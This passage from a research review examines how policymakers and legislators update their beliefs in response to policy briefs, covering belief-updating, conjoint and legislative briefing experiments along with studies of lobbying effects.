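Some of this is because the tablet accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1. An official who expected 0.4, saw a finding of 0.5 and gave it a third of the weight should have moved to 0.43, but the tablet would still have recorded 0.4. Other officials may have been very sure of their initial estimates, but nearly everyone was willing to pay for the results, which makes that less likely.

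The researchers asked for the new estimate only minutes after showing the result, so the experiment can't show that the change lasted. Some officials may have changed their answer because they thought the researchers wanted them to, but if that were the main explanation, more of them would probably have repeated the study's number. Changed beliefs also made officials more interested in acting. Those whom the studies had made more optimistic bid more for practical advice on how to run a programme. In a separate experiment with mayors, the same team tested whether research information changes what municipalities do.

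### Overconfidence and good news

Hjort and colleagues asked each official for a single number, so they couldn't tell how sure anyone was. Vivalt and Coville measured certainty in a survey of 400 people, conducted mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, such as government programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or practitioners, mainly staff of the two banks and of aid agencies.

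Each participant assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, which showed what they expected and how uncertain they were. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, even though they said they were less familiar with the programmes. Taken together, policymakers' expectations resembled the spread of results from 36 real studies of cash transfers. But each individual was too certain of their own estimate, and the formula implies that people like this will respond less to a brief than they should.

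The researchers then showed participants invented results from two further studies. One result was randomly set to be better or worse than the participant had expected, by the same amount in either case. The results also came with a narrow confidence interval (the range within which the true effect plausibly lies), a wide one or none. Participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the interval. Together, these habits could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than Bayes' rule would give, and to be too confident in that estimate.

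Policymakers did not show these biases significantly more than researchers did. Vivalt and Coville suggest that the two groups began with different beliefs because they had seen different evidence, not because they process evidence differently. In a follow-up experiment, people responded more to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Briefs can easily apply this finding, since most officials probably learn more from "a trial with 5,000 pupils" than from an interval.

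The finding about good news conflicts with the Brazilian experiment, where officials responded about equally to results above and below their expectations. Vivalt and Coville had the cleaner test, because they set how far the news was from each person's expectation. In Brazil the larger studies happened to find smaller effects, so bad news tended to come from better evidence, which could have hidden a preference for good news. When Hjort and colleagues analyzed larger and smaller studies separately, they still found no clear preference, but the estimate for the larger ones was imprecise. The Brazilian experiment did have the advantage of using real studies, whereas Vivalt and Coville's were hypothetical.

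### Briefs about plain facts

Beliefs about basic facts ought to be easier to correct than beliefs about which policies work. In *Hierarchy and Information*, Rogger and Somani (2018) surveyed 1,831 officials in 382 organisations across the Ethiopian government. They asked about figures the officials' work depended on, such as their district's population or the number of children in primary school, and checked the answers against official data. Half of the officials were wrong about the population by 50 per cent or more. Education officials and other specialists did no better on their own subjects.

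Before the survey, a random subset of officials received a document with exactly the figures they would be asked for. These "evidence briefings" were written papers in the format of the government's internal circulars. They reduced officials' errors by 0.28 of a standard deviation. That is a worthwhile gain, but many officials evidently hadn't read the figures or didn't remember them, since those who had done both would have made almost no errors.

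All of the improvement came from organisations with below-average management. Rogger and Somani attribute this to incentives, arguing that where managers expect staff to know the numbers, staff have already looked them up and a brief adds little. In poorly managed offices, a brief can tell staff what they haven't looked up, though better management might get them to learn it without briefs.

Even this modest result may not hold for other kinds of information. In *Don't Know, Don't Care?*, Agness, Dupas and colleagues (2026) gave local officials in Ethiopia information about local conditions and about which public services citizens wanted. In three experiments, the officials showed little demand for the information and did not update their beliefs or change their policies. Officials may find it easier to accept a population figure than to accept that citizens want something other than what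 their office provides.

### When the evidence says that something doesn't work

It is harder to change readers' beliefs with a brief that reports no effect, because accepting the finding usually means giving up on something. In *Learning about Cumulative Learning*, Nellis, Dunning and colleagues tested this at a one-day event in Washington for people who work on governance and democracy. Most of the 55 participants were practitioners in charities, think tanks and government.

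The evidence came from six coordinated field experiments in five countries, which tested whether voters change their behaviour when they learn how well their politicians have performed. All six found little or no effect. Each participant heard four presentations in random order: the results of one of these experiments, a combined analysis of five of them, an older study from Brazil that had found a large effect, and a placebo talk without results. Before the first presentation and after each one, participants predicted the result of an experiment whose findings they hadn't seen.

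Their predictions improved a great deal. The share who expected bad news about a politician to have no statistically significant effect on votes in the unseen experiment rose from 27 per cent at the start to 71 per cent by the end. The order of the presentations made no clear difference to their final beliefs, so they don't seem to have simply trusted whatever they heard first or last.

But 61 per cent still thought the bad news would make voters somewhat less likely to support the politician. When Nellis and colleagues asked them to divide an imaginary million dollars among three kinds of programme, the share for informing voters fell by only six percentage points. Participants had learned to predict the next study's result, but they hadn't fully accepted that the programme was useless. These positions can both be reasonable, because a study can fail to detect an effect that is real but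 small. Participants may also have thought the programme would work in other countries or with a better design. Either belief would give an organisation a reason to keep funding it after six discouraging results.

They did not become noticeably more sceptical of experiments. Their average rating of the value of randomised trials fell from 3.85 to 3.70 out of 5.

Briscese and List found a less comfortable reaction among American officials who run college savings accounts and similar state programmes. Most states offer small financial incentives for opening these accounts, but nobody had tested the incentives in an experiment until Briscese and List did, and they found no significant effect on participation. They told a randomly chosen group of officials the result and compared their answers with those of officials who hadn't heard it, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute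 at the University of Chicago.

The officials who knew the result were less interested in expanding the scheme and more interested in paying for new evaluations. That response was sensible, but they also became more doubtful about the scientific approach in general. Members of the public who learned of the result still supported policy experiments but lost some trust in the government institutions that had run the trial.

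In terms of the formula, these officials lowered their opinion of the policy and raised their estimate of the error in studies like this one. Some readers of a brief with unwelcome news will therefore give less weight to the next brief too. The Washington participants may have been less troubled because 70 per cent had worked on evaluations before and would have been familiar with null results.

### Whether politicians read evidence through their politics

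Much of this evidence is consistent with readers who are overconfident but honest. A more pessimistic view is that policymakers, especially politicians, engage in what psychologists call motivated reasoning, where they reason towards the conclusion they want. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) prominently defend this view of politicians, and Nellis and colleagues cite earlier work by the same group to support the claim that people often discount evidence against what they already think.

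It is plausible that politicians resist evidence against their positions. A politician may have campaigned on a position, and her party and voters may punish her for dropping it. She also argues for a living, so she can find fault with an inconvenient study more easily than most people. But the best-known evidence that people in general resist unwelcome findings comes from students. In a 1979 experiment that Beynon and colleagues describe, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed 48 undergraduates two supposed studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one on each side. Supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and their views ended up further apart.

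Motivated reasoning and a firm prior can look the same, because in both cases the reader barely changes her mind. A reader with a firm prior gives little weight to any study, whether or not it supports her view, while a motivated reader gives little weight only to unwelcome ones. More and better evidence will eventually persuade the reader with a firm prior, but it may just give the motivated reader more to object to.

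Even a lopsided reaction to evidence doesn't prove bias, because someone with good grounds for a belief can reasonably suspect that a study contradicting it contains a mistake. A physicist would likewise suspect a faulty instrument before giving up the conservation of energy.

Hjort and colleagues looked for this pattern in Brazil. Officials gave somewhat less weight to results that pushed them further in the direction they already leaned than to results that pulled them back, which is the opposite of what they would have done if they had been protecting their beliefs. Mayors who could stand for re-election did not respond systematically differently from those who couldn't.

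That is evidence against the idea that politicians are generally closed to research, but it is a weak test of whether politics stops them from changing their beliefs. An official who expects a preschool programme to have a large effect isn't necessarily committed to it politically, and Brazilian parties may not disagree much about helping small children learn. Left-leaning mayors did give more weight to the studies, although Hjort and colleagues treat such differences between groups as suggestive at best. The officials also answered in private, away from colleagues and voters.

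The format may matter too. The tablet gave officials one number, which is hard to misread. A brief contains several findings, some caveats and a recommendation, so readers can pick the part they like. Two of the people Beynon and colleagues interviewed remembered their brief fairly well but hadn't noticed that it contradicted their views on biofortification.

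## Which parts of the evidence policymakers give weight to

An official reading a policy brief judges several things at once, such as the size of an effect, the quality of the study and the cost of the programme. Asking officials which of these matter to them is unreliable, because few people will admit to ignoring the quality of a study. Researchers instead use a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between invented options with randomly assigned features, and infer from the choices which features mattered.

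### An experiment with 15 features

In November 2025 the People Lab, a research group at Harvard that studies government workers, ran a conjoint experiment with 1,713 employees of American cities and counties. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports the results. Each respondent imagined that a manager in a fictional city had asked for ways to reduce evictions, youth crime or burnout among staff. They saw four tables, each comparing two programmes on 15 features, including the result, the method and size of the evaluation, the cost and the local politics. After each table they chose which programme, if either, they would recommend.

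Because the computer set the features independently, programmes with large effects were on average no cheaper, more popular or better studied than programmes with none. The influence of a feature is therefore a simple difference:

influence of a large effect = share of large-effect programmes recommended − share of no-effect programmes recommended

Spohn and colleagues found that officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with none. This difference was more than three times that for any other feature. It would arise, for example, if officials recommended 50 per cent of the programmes with a large effect and 22 per cent of those with none.

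| Difference between programmes | Change in recommendations (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance. Officials also preferred programmes that could use existing staff, budgets or schemes, by 5.4 points. A successful replication barely increased their preference for a programme unless the second study had found a larger effect than the first.

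Preferring programmes that work is sensible, so the 28 points are not worrying in themselves. The 2.2 points are also less worrying than they look, because a randomised experiment makes both good and bad results more believable. An official who understood this would favour a programme more if it had succeeded in a randomised experiment and less if it had failed in one. The tables included both kinds of result, so the two reactions could partly cancel out.

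The stronger evidence that officials overlooked method is that a large effect helped a programme about as much when it came from a focus group as from a randomised experiment. A focus group, which is a guided discussion with participants, can't show what would have happened to them without the programme. Under Bayes' rule, the same result should count for much less if it comes from a weaker study.

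Sample size should also have mattered a great deal. The fictional city had an eviction rate of 6 per cent, so a study of 20 renters would include about one eviction, and the city could learn almost nothing from it. In a study of 5,000 renters split evenly into two groups, a drop from 6 to 4.5 per cent would mean roughly 112 evictions in one group and 150 in the other, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Officials gave the larger study only 3.2 points more.

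The wording of the result made a bigger difference than that. A drop in the eviction rate from 6 to 4.5 per cent can be described as a fall of 1.5 percentage points, half a standard deviation (a measure of how much eviction rates vary between cities) or 25 per cent. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when the table gave the percentage change than when it gave either of the other two.

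These results come from a small and unusual part of local government. The researchers emailed 227,721 employees and 0.7 per cent took part, although some emails probably never arrived because they had to guess the addresses. Only 2.5 per cent of respondents, or about 43 people, were elected. Most respondents were junior managers or frontline staff, and 72 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic. People who volunteer for a survey about evidence probably care more about it than their colleagues do, so the typical official may pay even less attention to method.

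The ranking of features also depends on the options the researchers offered. They contrasted a large effect with none, and a narrower range would have made effect size look less important. The tables may also have led officials to give effect size more weight by showing the two programmes side by side. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, found that US government policymakers normally respond too little to differences in impact. They valued a programme with 10 per cent more impact only about 3.3 per cent more. Two aids, one of which showed programmes side by side, raised that to about 5.3 per cent. A brief usually describes only one programme, so its readers may respond less to effect size than the officials in the People Lab study did.

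### The halo effect

Spohn and colleagues also asked officials to rate the programmes on several qualities. When the effect was large, officials thought the evidence was more trustworthy and the result more likely to hold elsewhere, even though nothing else about the study had changed. Psychologists call this a halo effect, where one attractive quality leads people to assume others.

The rise in perceived trustworthiness was 0.33 of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a large-effect programme would be higher than one of a no-effect programme about 59 times in 100, instead of the 50 expected if effect size made no difference. The shift is modest but nearly as large as the 0.38 rise in how expensive officials rated a programme when the table showed that it cost more.

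The halo effect around large results is partly rational. With the same number of participants, a large difference is less likely than a small one to be due to chance, and many tables left out statistical significance. But that is no reason to expect the result to carry over to another city. A startling result often calls for more suspicion, because small, noisy studies produce more extreme estimates than large ones.

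Spohn and colleagues suggest that the halo may explain why officials gave method so little weight. They didn't test this directly, which would have meant removing the halo and seeing whether the recommendations changed.

### Education officials judging studies without results

Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,079 officials in American state and district education agencies. The officials chose which of two studies would be more useful for a decision about charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The descriptions covered each study's design, its size and where it was done, but left out its findings so that these couldn't influence how officials judged the study.

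These officials cared much more about a study's size. Raising the sample from 500 students to 2,000 made them 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study, and running it at ten sites instead of one made them 14 points more likely. They were 0.3 points less likely to choose a study for every percentage point by which its poverty rate differed from their own district's.

The education officials in Nakajima's study had no clear preference for experiments, even though federal law directs education agencies to treat experiments as the strongest evidence. About 81 per cent of the officials she invited completed both surveys, so the People Lab's tiny response rate is unlikely to be the only reason the officials in its study ignored research methods. Nakajima's sample was also biased, because everyone in it had signed up for professional training.

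The contrast over sample size suggests that officials know a larger study is better but overlook this when they see an attractive result. Brazilian officials also gave larger studies somewhat more weight, and they saw one result at a time with the number of participants beside it. But the two American experiments also differ in other ways, since Nakajima asked officials to judge studies on six features, while the People Lab asked them to judge programmes on 15.

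Officials may be indifferent to experiments because they don't recognise them. Both research teams described the method in plain words, so respondents had to work out why random selection matters. About three-quarters of Nakajima's officials answered a question on random assignment correctly, and officials were 1.3 points more likely to choose the experiment for each additional correct answer on an 11-question test of scientific reasoning. Keeble (2026), in *Do Policymakers Distinguish Correlation from Causation?*, is testing this more directly by asking policymakers how convincing a piece of evidence is and whether they would rely on it. The trial is due to finish in March 2027.

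### The temptation for people who write briefs

Someone who wants a city to adopt a programme can exploit the halo effect without writing anything false, by leading with the largest estimate, giving it as a percentage change and putting the method in a footnote. Readers then become more likely to recommend the programme, and they also overrate the study behind it.

She might reply that the programme works, that rival groups write this way, and that a careful brief nobody acts on helps no one. But an official can't tell her apart from a writer who is just as confident and wrong. Her method also favours bad evidence, because weak studies produce more than their share of very large estimates. A group that picks studies for how well they persuade will end up putting exaggerated numbers in its briefs, and may come to believe them.

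Disclosing a study's method is not enough to fix this. The People Lab's officials could see in the table that a result came from a focus group, but they still recommended the programme almost as often. A writer who discloses the method therefore loses very little support, but she also does little to warn the reader. If she thinks a study overstates the effect, she should lead with the number she believes, or say outright that the study can't show whether the programme works. She can also give the percentage change and the underlying rates together, as in "evictions fell by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5 per cent".

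A short explanation of a study's method can have more effect than a label. In a second experiment, Nakajima asked the same officials to predict how much charter schools in one city would raise maths scores. Some then saw only researchers' estimate of the effect, while others also read a plain explanation that the researchers had compared children who won and lost lotteries for school places. Immediately afterwards, both groups gave the estimate about 35 per cent of the weight in their new predictions. Six weeks later, those who had seen only the estimate gave it 7 per cent, and those who had also read the explanation gave it 20 per cent.

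Neither version significantly changed where officials later ranked charter schools among their own agencies' priorities. This is a demanding test, because an official can believe that charter schools raise scores and still think a teacher shortage is more urgent.

A trusted third party could also judge the method for the reader. In *Evaluating use of evidence in U.S. state governments*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran a conjoint experiment with civil servants in three states and found that an "evidence-based" rating moved their preferences towards more rigorous studies. This only helps if the rating is independent, because a writer who rates her own evidence can make it more credible without its method being sound.

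### What officials want to know and what researchers report

The People Lab also compared what officials responded to with what researchers publish. A companion analysis, *What makes research adoptable at scale?* (Spohn, Linos and colleagues, 2026), used the AI model GPT-4o to code 15,995 documents from 27 research organisations and clearinghouses (which collect evidence on what works). Fewer than 12 per cent of the documents mentioned political context, about 30 per cent gave costs and fewer than 2 per cent reported a replication, but 88 per cent described the evaluation method and 72 per cent gave the sample size. The researchers warn that the model's coding may be unreliable or biased.

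Part of this mismatch is unavoidable. The experiment's political information, such as whether the council supported the programme, was about the respondent's own fictional city. A researcher evaluating a scheme in Denver can't know what the council in Tampa thinks of it, but the author of a brief for Tampa can find out. This is one of the more useful things a brief can add to the research it summarises.

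Officials who ignore a study's methods risk relying on weak evidence. Only 14 per cent of the same documents met the researchers' standard for credible evidence that a programme works. A study had to be a randomised trial or use one of three statistical designs that try to imitate one. It also needed a large enough sample, a realistic setting and plausible assumptions. Another 72 per cent used methods that can't establish whether a programme works, though some may not have been intended to test one. When the researchers dropped every check except the one on study design, the number of programmes that appeared to achieve a given outcome rose from 115 to 295.

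### Four versions of one brief

Conjoint tables are not briefs, and a good writer might present the same evidence more persuasively than a table does. Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, tested this with 331 elected local officials, out of 7,950 they had invited. The brief was about how zoning rules can reduce obesity. Each official read one of four versions at random:

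- a standard version, with the facts in plain language.
- a narrative version, which contrasted the daily lives of people in two differently zoned areas.
- a risk version, with statistics in more familiar terms and graphics.
- a mixed version, with both the stories and the risk graphics.

Overall, 87 per cent of officials found their brief easy to understand, 77 per cent found it believable and 42 per cent said they were likely to use it. No version of the brief was clearly best on these measures.

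The versions did differ on whether the brief gave local governments a strong reason to act. About 80 people read each version, and 58.5 per cent of those who read the standard one (48 people) agreed that it did, against 31.7 per cent (26 people) for the narrative one. A gap this wide is unlikely to arise by chance, even allowing for the number of questions asked. The narrative version affected readers emotionally more than the others did, but it evidently persuaded fewer of them that their council should act. In Schiff and Schiff's trial, stories were as effective as facts at getting state legislators to click, so a story may work better in the email than in the brief itself.

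Dodson and colleagues also strongly recommend including local data, because officials who said local data mattered to them had seven times the odds of saying they would use the brief. This is much weaker evidence than the comparison of versions. Local data mattered to 92 per cent of the officials, so only about 26 were left for comparison, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 53. The researchers also didn't randomise whether a brief contained local data. Purtle and colleagues did randomise whether their emails included state figures, and the figures didn't clearly increase engagement.

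Legislators and their staff may want different kinds of briefs. *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?* (Petkovic, Welch and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of four briefs on breast cancer screening with 291 state policymakers. Among briefs with state-level figures, legislators said they were more likely to use the one built on data, while their staff preferred the one built on a story. The subgroups were small, so the finding needs repeating before anyone writes separate briefs for legislators and staff.

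### Liking a brief, planning to use it and using it

In Dodson and colleagues' trial, more than twice as many officials found the brief easy to understand as said they were likely to use it, and nobody checked how many actually used it. Researchers often measure whether officials like a brief or say they will use it and then write about "use", which makes both easy to confuse with actual use.

An official can like a brief for its writing but have no decision to apply it to. She can plan to use it and then find that the zoning vote it applies to is two years away. She may also say yes when asked whether she will use it, to be helpful or to look like someone who reads research. The placebo group in Beynon and colleagues' trial showed that even reports of past use are unreliable.

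*What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making* (Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 evaluations that compared policymakers who received help with evidence to others who did not. Only seven measured whether policymakers used evidence, and those typically relied on the policymakers' own reports. For example, *When the messenger is more important than the message*, a trial of policy briefs in French-speaking Africa, mainly measured how good readers thought the brief was and whether they reported using it. According to Nduku and colleagues, reported use depended partly on which organisation the brief named as its author. It is hard to know whether those readers acted differently or only described their actions differently.

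In a Canadian trial of 108 public health departments, which Petkovic and colleagues summarise, some departments received a series of emails about research on preventing childhood obesity. The emails had no significant effect on how far departments said they had considered evidence in a recent decision. However, the number of relevant policies and programmes that these departments were running rose by about 1.7, a statistically significant increase. Researchers who asked only about the use of evidence would have concluded that the emails had failed, although counting programmes also misses departments that consider the research and decide to keep their existing programmes.

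## Whether briefings change the positions legislators take

Legislators leave a public record of their positions when they cosponsor a bill, vote for it or endorse it on social media, so researchers can check whether a briefing changed a position without relying on legislators' own accounts. The best evidence that briefings work comes from a doctoral student who spent two sessions as an unpaid intern in a state legislature.

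### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes experiments in the lower house of an unnamed Southern state, whose 99 members work part-time and have little staff. In 2015, Zelizer was the intern for the bipartisan Veterans Caucus and offered members one-on-one briefings on pending bills.

Members had few other ways to learn about these bills. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier. After the committee closed, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 to 4.7 per cent. Something else could have caused the drop, but it is what one would expect if legislators are less likely to cosponsor a bill when they don't know what it does.

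The experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 bills, nearly all the veterans' bills of that session. For each legislator, Zelizer drew four bills at random. He went to the legislator's office with a one-page summary of each bill and talked through the problem, the cost and the change in the law. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he said the conversation took about 15 minutes for all four bills. He left out who supported or opposed each bill and told legislators that the caucus hadn't endorsed any of them. All 76 legislators agreed to meet, and 74 did so in person.

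One of the bills concerned a state scholarship that stopped paying after a set number of course credits. Students training to be military officers have to take extra courses, so they could lose up to two semesters of support. The bill exempted those courses from the limit, at a cost to the state of more than $200,000 a year.

Each legislator was briefed on some bills and not others, which gave 1,216 legislator-bill pairs to compare. Legislators cosponsored the bill in 74 of the 912 pairs without a briefing (8.1 per cent) and in 41 of the 304 pairs with one (13.5 per cent). The difference is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 9.6. After adjusting for how popular each bill was and how readily each legislator cosponsored bills, Zelizer estimated the effect at 5.0 points, with an interval of 1.6 to 8.4.

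The published article, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (2018), reports this as a 60 per cent increase over the baseline rate:

5.0 points ÷ 8.1 per cent = 0.62, or about 60 per cent

Both numbers are correct, but the percentage sounds much more impressive. A 5-point effect means one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill. Over the experiment, that comes to about 16 extra signatures, or one per bill.

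The extra signatures came mostly from likely supporters. The briefing doubled the cosponsorship rate, from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent, among legislators with an average record of cosponsoring bills by the same sponsor, but made hardly any difference among those who rarely did so.

Zelizer found that briefings had about the same effect for bills that reached the floor (5.8 points) as for bills that didn't (5.2 points), though only six bills reached the floor. This suggests that the briefings did more than remind legislators that the bills existed, since every member hears about bills that reach the floor anyway and a reminder should have less effect on those.

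### A bill with a mistake in it

One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error so serious that powerful interest groups opposed it. The sponsor corrected the error only after Zelizer had held his briefings, which were critical of the bill. Among legislators who were briefed on this bill, 62 per cent cosponsored it and 76 per cent voted for it, compared with 78 per cent and 93 per cent of those who were not.

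These percentages cover only 76 legislators. About 51 of the 55 without a briefing voted for the bill, compared with 16 of the 21 who had one. Based on the standard errors, the approximate interval for the difference in votes runs from 34 points lower with a briefing to 1 point higher, and the interval for cosponsorship is even wider. Zelizer also warns that he singled out this bill after the fact.

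The result still helps to rule out the idea that legislators signed just to please the intern, because his visit should then have raised support for this bill too. It also suggests that a briefing can go out of date. The sponsor fixed the error before he asked for cosponsors on the floor, so some legislators may have been judging the bill by a flaw it no longer had.

This bill also distorts the average, because it attracted 56 of the 115 signatures in the experiment. For the other 15 bills, Zelizer's counts imply a cosponsorship rate of 9.9 per cent with a briefing and 3.6 per cent without one. A favourable briefing therefore probably raised cosponsorship by somewhat more than 5 points.

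### Colleagues in the same office

Most members of this legislature shared an office suite with a colleague, and their assistants sat together in a common room. Zelizer had a desk in one of these rooms and noticed that the assistants talked all day. If a legislator passed on what Zelizer had told her, the colleague who shared her suite was the most likely person to hear it.

In 2016 he returned with 16 new bills and 81 legislators. This time he arranged the random draw so that he never briefed two people in the same suite on the same bill. He then combined the two years to estimate what a briefing did to a legislator who hadn't received it but whose suite-mate had. The intervals here are approximate, calculated from his standard errors:

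| Who received the briefing on the bill | Effect on the legislator's cosponsorship, in percentage points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the legislator | 4.5 | 0.8 to 8.2 |
| Only the suite-mate | 3.5 | 0.4 to 6.6 |
| Both | 11.8 | 6.1 to 17.5 |

By this estimate, hearing about a bill through a colleague was nearly 80 per cent as effective as hearing about it from the intern. A later article on the same experiments gave a lower figure, reported to Niskanen Center listeners as about 60 per cent. The intervals are wide enough to include either figure.

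The effect on suite-mates was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. Zelizer takes this to mean that legislators ask a colleague for guidance only once they have to vote.

Earlier studies had found less influence between legislators. One used the lottery for office space in Congress and detected no consequential influence between neighbours. Zelizer's result may differ because the legislators in that study chose their suites, usually to be near friends, and none shared with a member of the other party. Christian Fong, a political scientist interviewed in the same podcast, found an effect in Congress similar to Zelizer's. When a member joined a committee in the middle of a session, colleagues who usually cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times over the session on the committee's issues. Someone who can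 give only a few briefings might therefore do best to brief the member whom others already follow on the subject.

### The same information from lobbyists

Most people who want to brief a legislator don't work for a bipartisan caucus. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists, none of whom changed legislators' positions by a detectable amount.

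The first of these experiments was part of Zelizer's return visit in 2016. He briefed some legislators, and a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' causes briefed others, using the same research on the same 16 bills. The veteran was well known in the building and met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with a well-paid legislature that sits all year. In 2016 a private college's in-house lobbyist asked nearly every member to tweet support for two items in the state budget, one for student aid and one for building grants to colleges. The lobbyist also emailed each of them a one-page research report, twice, on one of the two items, chosen at random for each member. The lobbyist repeated this in 2017 and sent the report by post as well. In 2018 the president of an association of colleges emailed roughly half the members,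 asking them to tweet about student aid, and did not email the rest.

The table sets these results beside those for Zelizer's own briefings. The intervals after the first row are again approximate.

| Who provided the information | Legislators in the study | Public support without it | Effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caucus intern, 2015 | 76 | 8.1% | 5.0 (1.6 to 8.4) |
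| Caucus intern, 2016 | 81 | 16.3% | 4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) |
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | 81 | 16.3% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 210 | 2.9% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 206 | 3.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| Association president, 2018 | 196 | 0% | 0 (no usable interval) |

In 2018 nobody in either group tweeted. Because only 96 legislators were contacted, the true rate of tweeting among contacted legislators could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

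The lobbyists did get attention. Several offices sent form letters about the importance of education, and one staffer promised to show the email to a senator who had been unwell. Two staffers wrote that their legislator had publicised support, and a legislator replied personally that he was "on board" and talking to the chair of the higher education committee. That conversation may have helped the college more than any tweet, but the experiment could not measure it. Like the meetings that Kalla and Broockman arranged for campaign donors, these replies are evidence of access but provide little evidence about legislators' positions.

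Sending the report a second time didn't increase endorsements either. Legislators who received the report on an item in both years endorsed that item 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for those who never received the report.

### Lobbying over a meal

In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) tested whether the location of a lobbying meeting matters. They worked with a lobbying firm that asked a third of California's state legislators to meet in their Capitol offices and another third to meet in a local restaurant, and didn't contact the rest. In both settings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staff member to support a state policy and post that support on social media.

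The office meetings made no difference, but the restaurant meetings did. The size of the effect is unclear. In Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers say that legislators lobbied socially were more than 25 points more likely to support the policy than those in either other group. Camp and colleagues cite 12 points for the same study. The larger figure might be the effect on those who had the meal and the smaller one the effect of the offer, but neither account explains the gap. One of the researchers is also a partner at a lobbying firm. That doesn't invalidate a randomised comparison, but it would be good for someone else to repeat the study.

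The lobbyist made the same request in both places, so better evidence can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people at a restaurant are in a better mood and are interrupted less, and that giving up time outside the office signals that the request matters. As in Zelizer's experiment, the approach worked least well on legislators whose views were far from the group's.

### Why the results conflict

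Camp and colleagues think legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an outside advocate. The 2016 experiment was well designed to test this, because the staffer and the advocate discussed the same bills in the same building. But the estimated gap between their effects is 5.2 points, with an interval of very roughly −2 to 13, so it could be due to chance. The staffer's effect that year isn't distinguishable from zero either.

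The experiment also had only one person in each role. The "staffer" was Zelizer, a visiting student in his second year as an unpaid intern, and the "outsider" had once been a legislative intern himself. Any difference in their results could come from their manner as easily as from their position. Trust in the source is still a plausible explanation, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

Timing might also explain the results in the Northern state. Lobbyists may have more influence while a bill is still in draft, and the college's budget items were already heading for the floor. But timing can't explain the advocate's failure, because he and Zelizer were working on the same bills at the same stage.

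The experiments with lobbyists may also have been too small to detect an effect. The advocate's results make an effect of 5 points unlikely, but not one of 2 or 3. For the college lobbyist, a 60 per cent increase from such a low baseline would be only about 2 points, which neither year's experiment could reliably detect alone. Across both years, legislators tweeted support in about 8 of 416 cases where they had the research report and about 13 of 416 where they had only the request. That result would be unlikely if the report had raised support by 60 per cent.

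The kind of act the lobbyists requested probably doesn't explain why they failed. Legislators hardly ever tweeted about these budget items, even when a lobbyist asked them to. But a tweet has no formal weight, so if anything it should have been easier to get than a cosponsorship, which stays on the official record. In California the act was also a social media post, and a meal persuaded some legislators to make one. Cosponsoring a veterans' bill carried little political risk either way, since five of the six that reached the floor in 2015 passed without a vote against.

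None of these explanations accounts for all the results. Face-to-face contact isn't enough, because the advocate and the California office meetings both involved it. Email can work. Zelizer cites a 2009 experiment in which emails from a grassroots campaign made legislators 8 to 14 points more likely to vote for a smoke-free workplace bill. Camp and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which a phone call from an interest group made no difference, while calls from constituents may have persuaded some legislators. Politicians can learn things about their own electoral prospects from voters' messages that they can't learn from a research summary.

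The evidence suggests that a short, neutral briefing from someone with no stake in a bill can get a few likely supporters to sign it, at least when the subject is uncontroversial and unfamiliar to them. There is no good evidence that the same briefing has this effect when an interest group sends it.

### Research language in bills

A group can help legislators use research in their existing work instead of promoting particular bills. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration tested this approach in a trial by Crowley and colleagues, which compared its programme with a lighter service across 96 congressional offices. The Collaboration's staff asked the offices in the programme about their plans for child and family policy, then found and trained researchers in those fields. These offices could ask the researchers for a brief, testimony or comments on a draft bill.

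In the six months after the programme began, the 96 offices introduced 2,029 bills and resolutions, 405 of them about children and families. Coders found research language in 108 of those 405. About 23 per cent more programme offices than comparison offices introduced a bill with such language, and about 21 per cent fewer introduced one without it.

The researchers also surveyed the offices' staff, most of them legislative assistants. Staff in the programme rated conceptual use of research (using it to understand an issue) 7 per cent higher than the comparison group. Ratings of instrumental use (p = 0.77) and tactical use did not differ significantly between the groups.

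Crowley and colleagues suggest that the programme encourages open-ended conversation more than answers to specific policy questions. But the survey measured how much staff valued each kind of use, not how often they used research that way. An office could have copied a researcher's proposal into a bill without changing its general opinion of research.

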